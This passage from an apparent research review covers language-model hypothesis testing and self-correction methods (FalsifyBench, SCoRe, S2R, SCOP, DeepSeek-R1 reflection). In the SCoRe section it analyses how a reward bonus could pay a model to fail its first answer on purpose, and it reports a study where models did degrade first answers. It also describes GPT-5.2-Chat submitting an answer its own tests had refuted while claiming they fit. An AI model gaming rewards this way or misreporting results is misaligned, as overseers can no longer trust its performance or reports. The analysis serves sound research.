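The larger problem with the ratio is that an incompatible test is not always the best way to refute a guess. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had confused testing cases outside a guess with testing cases likely to prove it wrong. The two coincide in Wason's game because the usual guess is narrower than the rule. If the guess is "increasing by 2", the useful tests depend on what the hidden rule is:

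| Hidden rule | How the guess relates to it | Compatible test that refutes the guess | Incompatible test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Too narrow | None | 2, 4, 7 (fits the rule) |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlaps | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | 4, 6, 2 (fits the rule) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | None |
| Increasing by 2 | Identical | None | None |

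If the guess and the rule had no triples in common, every compatible test would refute the guess. This cannot happen at the start of the game if the first guess fits the example.

A player does not know which row applies, but can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute the guess. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases, the rule and the guess each cover 100, and 60 cases fit both. A random compatible test would refute the guess 40% of the time, because 40 of the 100 cases that fit the guess do not fit the rule. A random incompatible test would refute it only 4.4% of the time, because 40 of the 900 cases outside the guess fit the rule.

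More generally, if the guess and the rule each cover a share t of all cases, the guess wrongly includes as many cases as it misses. The two chances of refutation then satisfy

(chance for a compatible test) / (chance for an incompatible test) = (1 − t)/t.

With t = 0.1 this is 9, and it exceeds 1 whenever the rule covers less than half of all cases. So preferring compatible tests can be sensible when the guess is about the right size. This preference fails in Wason's game because "increasing by 2" covers only a small part of what the rule allows.

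Klayman and Ha also describe an earlier experiment in which the DAX and MED labels greatly improved people's success, although people made even fewer tests that they expected to fail. They treated the labels as two hypotheses and tried to confirm each. A triple chosen to confirm a guess about MED doesn't fit the matching guess about DAX, so a ratio computed from the DAX guess, as in *Failing to Falsify*, would count this attempt to confirm as an attempt to refute.

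Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are, such as "contains at least one odd number", which about seven in eight triples satisfy. But the test rules also include "all prime numbers" and "all cube numbers". If a model sees 97, 67, 37 and guesses "contains a prime" when the rule is "all prime numbers", only a test compatible with the guess, such as 97, 4, 6, can refute it.

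The results by rule type suggest that this matters. On five rules about number properties, including those about primes and cubes, Dual-Goal raised the ratio for all six thinking models but lowered success for four of them. QwQ-32B, for example, won 13 of 25 games, down from 19. These samples are small, and the same prompt helped a great deal with rules about positive and negative numbers.

### FalsifyBench

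In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) built Klayman and Ha's analysis into a similar game with words. They criticise *Failing to Falsify* for not ensuring that the starting examples came from a narrower category than the rule, and for not tracking how each guess related to the rule. In their game, the rule might be "animal" and the three starting items might all be vertebrates. The natural first guess is then too narrow, and only testing an item that doesn't fit it can expose the mistake. The categories come from WordNet, a database of English words arranged in nested categories.

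Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. Unlike in the number game, the model could submit a guess and learn whether it was right. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of its games. It expected only 27% of its tests to fit its guess, an I:C ratio of about 2.7, which is far above any of the averages in *Failing to Falsify*. Most of the models without extended reasoning expected between 66% and 82% of their tests to fit, and none solved more than 41% of the games. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the share of such positive tests and the share of games solved was −0.78.

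GPT-5-mini then labelled how the guess related to the rule at every test. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests, so testing cases outside it was usually the right strategy. This supports using the ratio in games built this way, but not as a general measure of good reasoning.

A player who refutes a guess still has to replace it with a better one to win. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its current guess with 59% of its tests, the highest rate of any model, but GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B solved more games. In lost games, guesses more often overlapped only partly with the rule, and the stronger models often guessed rules about spelling or syllables. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost.

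In one of those games the rule was "artifact" and the starting items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. GPT-5.2-Chat quickly discovered that gears and springs also fit and that rocks and trees do not, but it never tried "man-made objects". It proposed that the words contain the letter "o" and tested "chair", "car" and "computer". All three fit the rule, which refuted the hypothesis because "chair" and "car" contain no "o". Despite this refutation, the model submitted "contains the letter 'o'" as its answer, claiming that all three words did.

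Bertolazzi and colleagues did not train any models or change their strategies, so their correlations cannot show that more negative testing would have won more games. Each model also judged its own games, so they checked whether judging errors could explain the results instead. Errors in the sampled judgements had no clear effect on success.

### Imitating 72,000 test turns

A prompt only helps when someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher's outputs, to make the effect of Think-in-Opposites permanent. The teacher played 1,600 games with that prompt, and the 45 tests in each game gave 72,000 examples. In each example, the student received the ordinary instructions and the game so far, and learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and triple. The student then played new games without the Think-in-Opposites prompt.

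The training rewarded neither refutations nor correct guesses. The examples included games the teacher lost and tests it ran after finding the rule. The student could learn only a way of choosing triples. The training and test rules were different, but some were similar, such as "all even" and "all odd", or "ascending" and "descending".

The team tried several combinations of student and teacher:

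| Student | Source of the training examples | Success | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | No training | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

Models trained on their own Think-in-Opposites turns did about as well without the prompt as the untrained models did with it (36% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger). The smaller model's increase in success was not quite significant (p = 0.053), but the increase in its ratio was significant.

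The only control is the 8B model that imitated the larger model's ordinary turns. Its success doubled, although its ratio did not rise significantly. It also outperformed the 8B model trained on its own Think-in-Opposites turns, so imitating a stronger player can evidently help a lot without special emphasis on refutation.

The best estimate of the special prompt's effect comes from comparing the two students of Qwen3-32B, which scored 44% and 59%, a difference of about 12 of the 80 test games. The paper does not test this difference for significance, and another table implies that the better student scored 65%, not 59%.

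Nobody trained a model on its own ordinary turns, which would show the effect of the extra training alone. That training might have some effect, because the thinking models broke the required format on 36% to 47% of turns in a sample of games, usually by stating a rule when the game required a triple. The program rejected those replies and prompted the model again, so training on even ordinary turns would teach a student to follow instructions more reliably.

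### Transfer to the Blicket task

Developmental psychologists use the Blicket task to study how children learn about causes. Some objects, called blickets, turn on a machine according to a hidden rule, for example only when all the blickets are on the machine. The player chooses which objects to place on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to identify both the blickets and the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues ran 192 games with four or eight objects.

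Qwen3-32B, trained only on the number game, improved from 57% to 77%, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. Both changes were highly significant. The untrained model did better, at 86%, when given a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for this task. The smaller model trained on its own turns went from 32% to 34% (p = 0.67), and its ratio did not rise significantly either. The habit of testing outside a guess therefore seems to have transferred in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

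### Transfer to mathematics

The team then gave the same models problems from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, and from Beyond AIME, a harder set of 100. When a model answered incorrectly, the team told it so and had it review its working and try again, up to five times. A problem counted as solved if any of the six attempts was correct.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | After training | Problems gained | Problems lost | p |
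|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 33% | 60% | 10 | 2 | 0.0386 |
| Qwen3-8B, Beyond AIME | 30% | 40% | 15 | 5 | 0.0414 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 73% | 80% | 4 | 2 | 0.6875 |
| Qwen3-32B, Beyond AIME | 52% | 54% | 6 | 4 | 0.7539 |

The paper gives the accuracies and p-values, which together determine the numbers of problems gained and lost. The test uses only those problems to calculate how often a split at least this uneven would occur by chance.

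The evidence for the smaller model is fragile. If the model had gained one fewer problem on either benchmark, the p-value for that benchmark would have been above 0.06. The team corrected for multiple comparisons when it tested the prompts, and applying the same correction to these four results would raise both of the smaller model's p-values to 0.083. The paper also reports no repeated runs, although a model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

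Even if the gain is real, it is not intrinsic self-correction, because the model was told that each failed answer was wrong. As in the answer-key experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised, the model also had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Imitation in SymCE made a model reject true theorems, and this test could not detect a similar tendency to reject correct answers.

Counting any success in six attempts also favors a model that gives more varied answers. The team proposes that a model with less confirmation bias will abandon a failed approach sooner, which would make its answers more varied. But greater randomness would also do this, and the experiment has no comparison with six independent attempts. The significance test covers only the final totals, so problems that the model solved on its first attempt would also count in favor of the training.

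The starting score is also suspiciously low. The untrained 8B model solved only 33% of the AIME 2025 problems in six attempts, while the *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports 73.8% for a model half its size on the previous year's competition. The prompt asked for concise working, and an output limit may also have cut off some answers. If so, training on game turns of about 1,700 tokens could have helped just by making the model finish sooner. Counting the unfinished answers before and after training would test this.

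There is another reason to doubt that falsification explains the gains in mathematics. The smaller model improved at mathematics but showed no clear change on the Blicket task, where the experiment could measure its choice of tests directly. The larger model improved on the Blicket task but gained little in mathematics, which may be because it had less room to improve there. Lack of room doesn't explain the smaller model's result on the Blicket task, where it had plenty of room to improve.

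The team did not test the 8B model that had imitated Qwen3-32B's ordinary turns on the AIME problems, where it could have served as a control. On GSM8K, with one attempt per problem, that model scored 93.7%, compared with 91.9% before training and 89.9% for the model trained on its own Think-in-Opposites turns. Training on the number game can therefore improve a model's math performance without any instruction to think in opposites, and the published results do not rule out the same explanation for the AIME gains.

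## SCoRe: rewarding a better second attempt

In the mathematics test of *Failing to Falsify*, the model tried again only after the team told it that its answer was wrong. Intrinsic self-correction requires a model to detect its errors without that feedback. At Google DeepMind, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this with SCoRe, the method presented in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. SCoRe was among the first methods to produce a clear gain from intrinsic self-correction, and later work often uses it as a baseline.

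### Two attempts at the same problem

The model solves a problem and then receives an instruction to correct any error its solution might contain. The wording is the same whether the solution was right or wrong. An answer checker scores both attempts during training, but the model cannot consult it afterwards.

One problem asks for the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The trained model first reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and claimed that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. On its second attempt it replaced 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3. The second attempt does not mention the mistake, because the instruction also tells the model to output only the final solution. It is therefore unclear from the transcript whether the model found the error or just solved the problem again.

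### Why imitating corrections failed

Kumar and colleagues first tried imitation. They sampled many two-attempt transcripts from Gemini 1.5 Flash and built training sets in two ways. STaR kept the transcripts in which the model had repaired a wrong answer. Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with separately sampled right ones. The team also made a version of each with added examples in which both attempts were right. The table gives results on 500 MATH problems, with the last two columns as shares of all problems:

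| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Every STaR training example began with a wrong answer, and the trained model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. This resembles the collapse in SymCE, where the imitation data contained only false conjectures. Adding examples in which both attempts were right prevented most of the damage, but it also halved the corrections under STaR and eliminated them under Pair-SFT, where the model learned to leave every answer unchanged.

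The other problem was that the data contained the original model's errors, and training changed which errors the model made. During Pair-SFT, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. In programming, Pair-SFT raised a model's success at fixing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the same model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

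*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch over three rounds of imitation. The third-round version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.5% when critiquing solutions from the second round and 24.8% when critiquing its own. But the first-round version also did worse on third-round solutions than on earlier ones, so some of the drop may be because the later solutions are harder to critique.

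### Why ordinary reinforcement learning also collapses

Reinforcement learning solves the problem of outdated errors because the model always practises on answers it has just written. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried simply rewarding the model when its second attempt was right. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

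On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The same weights produce both attempts, so what the model learns about solving problems tends to improve the first attempt too, leaving fewer errors to correct. A model that has learned to repeat its first answer gains nothing from a second attempt on a new problem where that answer is wrong.

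### Holding the first attempt still, then rewarding progress

SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second attempt and adds a penalty for changing the first. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Its weight was 0.1 in mathematics and 0.25 in code, compared with 0.01 for the general penalty. The model therefore keeps making roughly its original mistakes on the first attempt and can raise its reward only by improving the second.

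The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are

first attempt: r₁

second attempt: r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives these rewards for the four outcomes:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for first | Reward for second, no bonus | Reward for second, with bonus |
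|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bonus amounts to giving the second attempt eleven times its normal weight, though it looks like a special reward for corrections. If the first attempt was wrong, a right second attempt earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. If the first was right, the rewards are 1 and −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, where it would have been 1 without the bonus. Because the first attempt is already fixed when the model writes its second, subtracting r₁ does not change which second attempts the training favours, averaged over many samples. The extra weight could still help prevent collapse, since it makes the first attempt's reward comparatively small. A run with the extra weight but without the subtraction would test this reading.

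### Whether the bonus pays a model to fail first

The two rewards add up to 11 when the model corrects a wrong first answer, but only 2 when both answers are right. If training applied this total to the whole output, as standard GRPO does, a model could get more reward by deliberately answering wrong the first time. In a group of four outputs, one for each combination of right and wrong attempts, the output that corrects its answer would get an advantage of +1.41, and the one that is right both times would get only +0.14.

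SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own immediate reward. A wrong first attempt gets 0 even if the second attempt corrects it, so the model has no incentive to fail on purpose. This safeguard appears only in an appendix. The objective in the main text adds up the rewards for both attempts, and optimising that sum directly would reintroduce the incentive.

The appendix also describes a run that credited the first attempt with a share γ = 0.8 of the second's reward, with α set to 1. The model again stopped changing its answers, but this setting gave it no incentive to fail the first attempt on purpose. The first attempt's return is 1 + γ if both attempts are right, and γ(1 + α) if it fails and the second is certain to be right. Failing first therefore gives the higher return only when γα is greater than 1, and here it was 0.8. With α at 10, any γ above 0.1 would make failing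 first the better option.

The first attempts show no sign of deliberate failure. Their accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on HumanEval, a difference of only two out of 164 Python problems.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that, under a different reward, they saw models degrade the first answer so that there was something to correct. They train a model to argue against its own answer, rule on the argument and then answer again, and a single reward covers the first answer, the ruling and the final answer. In the published version of the reward, a right answer that survives the argument earns 2.4. A wrong answer that the model repairs without help from the argument also earns at most 2.4, so the model gains nothing by failing first. First-answer accuracy did not fall in runs with this version.

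### Results on mathematics and code

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro for code. They trained the coding model on one set of short Python problems and tested it on another.

| Test and model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
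| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, review lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, which is the 15.6-point improvement that the paper leads with. Spoiling fewer right answers accounts for 14.4 of those points, and repairing more wrong ones for only 1.2. The model spoiled 2% of its right answers, down from 30%. It repaired 14.5% of its wrong answers (29 of 200), up from 9.7% (23 of 237), a difference that could be due to chance. So the model mostly learned to leave its right answers alone when an instruction hinted that they were wrong. This selectivity is useful, and the model still made 29 repairs, unlike the Pair-SFT model, which changed nothing.

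The coding result is better evidence of repair. After training, the model fixed 25 of its 78 failed programs, up from 13 of 76, and broke 5 working ones, down from 8.

The team also trained versions of the mathematics model with one part of the method missing:

| Version | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 points |
| Trained on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 points |
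| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 points |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 points |
| Second stage by imitation (STaR) | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 points |

Removing either the first stage or the bonus reduced the improvement by about two points, or 11 and 9 problems out of 500 respectively. The paper doesn't report the spread across training runs, so these differences are suggestive at best. The comparison with single-attempt training matters more for choosing a method. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.8% with one attempt, and SCoRe reached 64.4% with two, a difference of 13 problems.

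The compute for a second attempt could instead produce another independent solution for a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues compared the two uses with a budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, debate did worse than voting at equal compute. Kumar's team trained the model on only two attempts per problem. Further rounds of revision added little, and accuracy levelled off within ten attempts.

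### SCoRe on open models

The Gemini weights are not public, so other groups have tested SCoRe by rebuilding it. Bao, Yu and colleagues ran it on two open 7-billion-parameter models, where its average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 63.0% and 73.9%, compared with 62.4% and 73.6% for a reinforcement method that rewards the final answer. Both groups that rebuilt SCoRe were comparing it with a method of their own, so small differences call for caution.

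Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. SCoRe raised the accuracy of first answers from 53.3% to 55.3% on the Qwen model and from 27.0% to 32.9% on the Gemma model. They then gave each trained model a first answer from its untrained version, together with another model's argument against that answer. The table covers the cases in which exactly one side was right:

| Model | Kept the right answer | Gave up the wrong answer |
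|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own counter-arguments | 89.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 24.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained on its own counter-arguments | 89.4% | 63.0% |

SCoRe taught the Gemini model to disregard an unsupported hint that its answer was wrong. In the new experiments it did little to help a model resist a mistaken argument, so what a model learns to resist seems to depend on the kind of challenge it practises on. The new runs lasted only 250 and 100 training steps, compared with 3,000 for the original MATH run, and longer training might have helped more.

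### S2R puts the checks inside one response

SCoRe has the model make a second attempt whether or not the first is correct. *PAG* (2025) has the model check each attempt and try again only if it finds an error. This keeps the model from superficially rewriting answers it judges correct, so PAG drops SCoRe's two-stage training.

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already put several attempts and checks inside a single response. The model attempts the problem, checks its answer, and repeats until it judges an answer correct. The team first taught this pattern by imitation, using 3,111 examples for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with up to four attempts each. The wrong attempts came from the model itself, and the training excluded their tokens so that the model would learn to imitate only the checks and the final correct solution.

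Existing models tended to check an answer by solving the problem again. Ma and colleagues compared this with checks that test the answer in some other way. With re-solving, Qwen2.5-Math-7B detected 57% of its wrong first answers and raised a false alarm on 9% of its right ones. With the other checks, it detected 68% of the wrong answers but raised a false alarm on 17% of the right ones. At those rates, about half of the errors reported by a model that is right 80% of the time would be false alarms. The team still preferred the other checks, arguing that re-solving is biased towards accepting the earlier answer.

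After imitation, the team tried two kinds of reinforcement. The outcome reward is +1 if the last attempt is right and −1 otherwise, and it applies to the whole response. The process reward scores each part separately, so an attempt earns +1 for being right and a check earns +1 for judging the attempt correctly, with −1 for failure in either case:

| Response | Outcome reward | Process rewards, in order |
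|---|---|---|
| Right attempt, "correct" | +1 | +1, +1 |
| Wrong attempt, "correct" | −1 | −1, −1 |
| Wrong attempt, "incorrect", right attempt, "correct" | +1 | −1, +1, +1, +1 |

Neither gives a model a reason to fail first. Under the outcome reward a repaired answer earns no more than one that was right immediately, and under the process reward the wrong attempt bears its own penalty. The scores on MATH-500 were as follows:

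| Starting model | Before | After imitation | + outcome reward | + process reward | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 49.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% | 51.4% |

In the last column, the model imitated an equal number of long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model. The paper's headline gain, from 51.0% to 81.6%, comes from imitation before any reinforcement learning. Self-correction probably does not account for all 30 points, because the same recipe added only 1.6 points to the Llama model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also began at 58.3% on GSM8K, where the two general-purpose models scored above 84%. A specialised mathematics model should not find grade-school problems that hard, so the low starting score probably reflects how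 it formatted or finished its answers, as in SymCE. Training the model on its own correct solutions, without the checks, would show how much the checks added. The lead over distillation from QwQ is 1.4 points, or seven problems.

The reinforcement stage gives clearer evidence about correction. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with either the process reward or the outcome reward led the model to fix a larger share of its wrong first answers and spoil a smaller share of its right ones. The process reward made the checks more accurate overall, but the outcome reward produced similar or better final answers, averaging 0.4 points higher across seven benchmarks on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2.1 higher on Llama, and 0.1 lower on Qwen2-7B. Ma and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward leaves the model freer to make mistakes on the way to a right answer, while the process reward, which scores each part, helps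 weaker models more.

The trained model also improved on tests outside mathematics. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, its final accuracy rose from 61.1% to 90.8%. Imitation had already brought it to 88.7%, and final accuracy alone does not show that the model caught more of its errors.

### Paying separately for the critique

In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to judge its own answer, revise it if necessary, and decide when to stop. They sampled responses in stages, trained the model on those that contained a suitable judgement and revision, and then used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. They report that the model did better than intrinsic self-correction without this training, and about as well as systems that use a separate reward model.

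*ScRPO* (2025) collects the model's wrong solutions during training, shows each one to the model marked as wrong, and asks for an analysis and a corrected answer. The model earns a reward only if the corrected answer is right. It therefore gets plenty of practice at fixing wrong answers but none at leaving correct ones alone, which was SCoRe's main gain in mathematics.

Bao, Yu and colleagues reward three parts of a response in their method, SCOP:

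- The first solution earns 1 if it is right.
- The critique earns m/n, where n is the number of corrections that the model samples after it and m is the number that are right. It loses 1 if hand-written rules detect an invented claim.
- The correction earns 1 + α if it is right.

The extra α does not depend on the first solution being wrong, so SCOP rewards two correct solutions more than a wrong solution followed by a correct one. The drawback is that it gives the model no special incentive to avoid repeating its first answer, which is the collapse SCoRe was designed to prevent.

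In the team's comparison, SCOP averaged 68.8% with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 78.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, about 5.8 and 4.5 points above SCoRe. SCOP started from critiques written by a 72-billion-parameter model, whereas SCoRe is designed to work without a stronger teacher.

The critique reward also measures only whether the corrections succeed, so it can reward a critique that didn't help. If a model would get six of eight corrections right after any critique, an empty one receives a reward of 0.75. Sampling some corrections without a critique and subtracting their success rate from the reward would leave only what the critique adds.

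## Reflection that appears when only the final answer is rewarded

Training in SCoRe, S2R and SCOP centers on checks or second attempts. DeepSeek used neither to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but the model still began to re-examine its own reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents this as evidence that a model with the right incentives can learn by itself to reflect on and verify its reasoning. Several groups have since measured how often such reflection changes an answer.

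### Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained to predict ordinary text, and trained it with GRPO without an imitation stage. They used a template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags, and did not depend on the content or length of the reasoning.

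Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer. Both length and accuracy jumped after the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, although the paper attributes the extra length solely to the model's own adaptation.

During training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections, and the team calls this an "aha moment". In their example, the model has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares twice to get an equation of degree four, later interrupts itself with "Wait, wait", and starts again. As printed, the new attempt squares the equation in the same way and breaks off before reaching an answer. The example shows the model reconsidering its work, but not correcting an error.

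The rise in accuracy also does not show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to correct its errors, because it could have become more accurate mainly by making fewer mistakes in the first place, as Gemini did when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only its second attempt.

### Detecting a change of strategy

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for "aha moments" in smaller models during GRPO training to find out whether these moments help. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player frees a car from a crowded grid. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics.

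The five runs produced 80 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at regular points in training. The researchers tested each checkpoint at four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is), generating eight answers per problem. This made 320 evaluations and about 1.04 million reasoning traces.

A program first searched each trace for cues such as "wait" or "actually". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had abandoned one strategy for another, and unclear cases counted as no shift. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with the majority view of human judges (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

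A shift in this sense is narrower than reflection, so a model that rechecks a sum and corrects it without changing its approach has not made a shift. The method also misses any change of strategy that the model makes without a verbal cue.

### Accuracy with and without a shift

The table pools all the checkpoints and temperatures for each model:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
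|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

The paper's headline comparison, 2.57% accuracy with a shift and 16.44% without, combines the three tasks for the smallest model. This exaggerates the difference, because about 83% of the shifted traces come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved anyway. The crossword result is also uncertain, because it rests on about 1,000 shifted traces and another table in the paper shows shifted traces as 6 points *less* accurate. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper gives a shift rate of 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

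The gap in mathematics is consistent across models, but it does not show that shifts do harm. Some of it arises because models shift more often on problems they are less likely to solve. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18 points to 8. Even on a single problem, shifts may be more common in traces where the first strategy is failing. If a shift raised the accuracy of those traces from 5% to 20%, traces with shifts could still be less accurate than the rest.

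The rarity of shifts is stronger evidence. Only 5.0% of Llama's traces contained a shift, and 28.2% of those were right. Even if the shift caused every one of those right answers, shifts would account for only about 1.4 points of accuracy. The corresponding limit for each Qwen model is about 0.4 points. Training raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 8 points, so most of the improvement probably had other causes.

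These models had at most 8 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,000 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and trained more than ten times as long, so the experiment does not rule out that its shifts were more productive.

### Triggering a second attempt

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also asked each model to try again, adding a prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. It added only half a point on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

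In mathematics, about 217,000 of the model's 320,000 first answers were wrong. The second attempt repaired 50,574 of the wrong answers (23.3%) and spoiled 23,500 of the right ones (22.8%). Second attempts were therefore better overall, but the similar rates give little sign that the model could tell which first answers needed correcting. The researchers take the counts as evidence that it was not just flipping answers at random. The main comparison also lacks a second attempt with a neutral prompt, so the cue itself may have contributed little.

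The gains were larger when the model was uncertain, as measured by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the notation of the first section, if the repair rate c equals the spoiling rate d, the change in accuracy is c(1 − 2p), which grows as first-attempt accuracy p falls. So if uncertain answers are more often wrong, a second attempt would raise accuracy more on those answers even if the model could not detect its errors.

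Spontaneous shifts were not reliably useful even when uncertainty was high. Among the most uncertain fifth of mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without. In the other four fifths, they were 22.9 points less accurate.

### How often a check changes anything

Most reflections do not involve a change of strategy, so other researchers have counted checks more broadly. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. The study used another model to find every point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and counted the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection.

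In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also looked at checks on intermediate results, using GPT-5 to label individual steps from four models on four sets of mathematics problems. About a third of all steps were reflective, and in Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result.

| | What counts as a check | When it is confirmatory | Confirmatory share |
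|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Text between two candidate answers | The answer stays right, or the same wrong answer returns | Over 90% |
| Long and colleagues | A step that verifies an earlier result | It finds no error and changes nothing | About 85–95% |

In Kang and colleagues' data, usually less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The tokens after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Both groups also found more reflection on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME problems, so models do not seem to check their work more when problems are harder.

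A high confirmatory share partly results from high accuracy, because checking a right answer can only confirm it or replace it with a wrong one. If 80% of a model's first answers are right and reflection raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, reflection must have corrected at least a tenth of the wrong answers. That repair rate is low, but higher than the confirmatory share alone suggests.

Even if few checks correct anything, a trace can contain enough of them to matter. At the rates Long and colleagues report, a trace of 300 steps might contain 100 reflective steps and 50 rechecks, of which roughly two to eight would correct something. Kang and colleagues' method cannot detect a correction made before the first candidate answer, because it counts all of that text as part of the first try.

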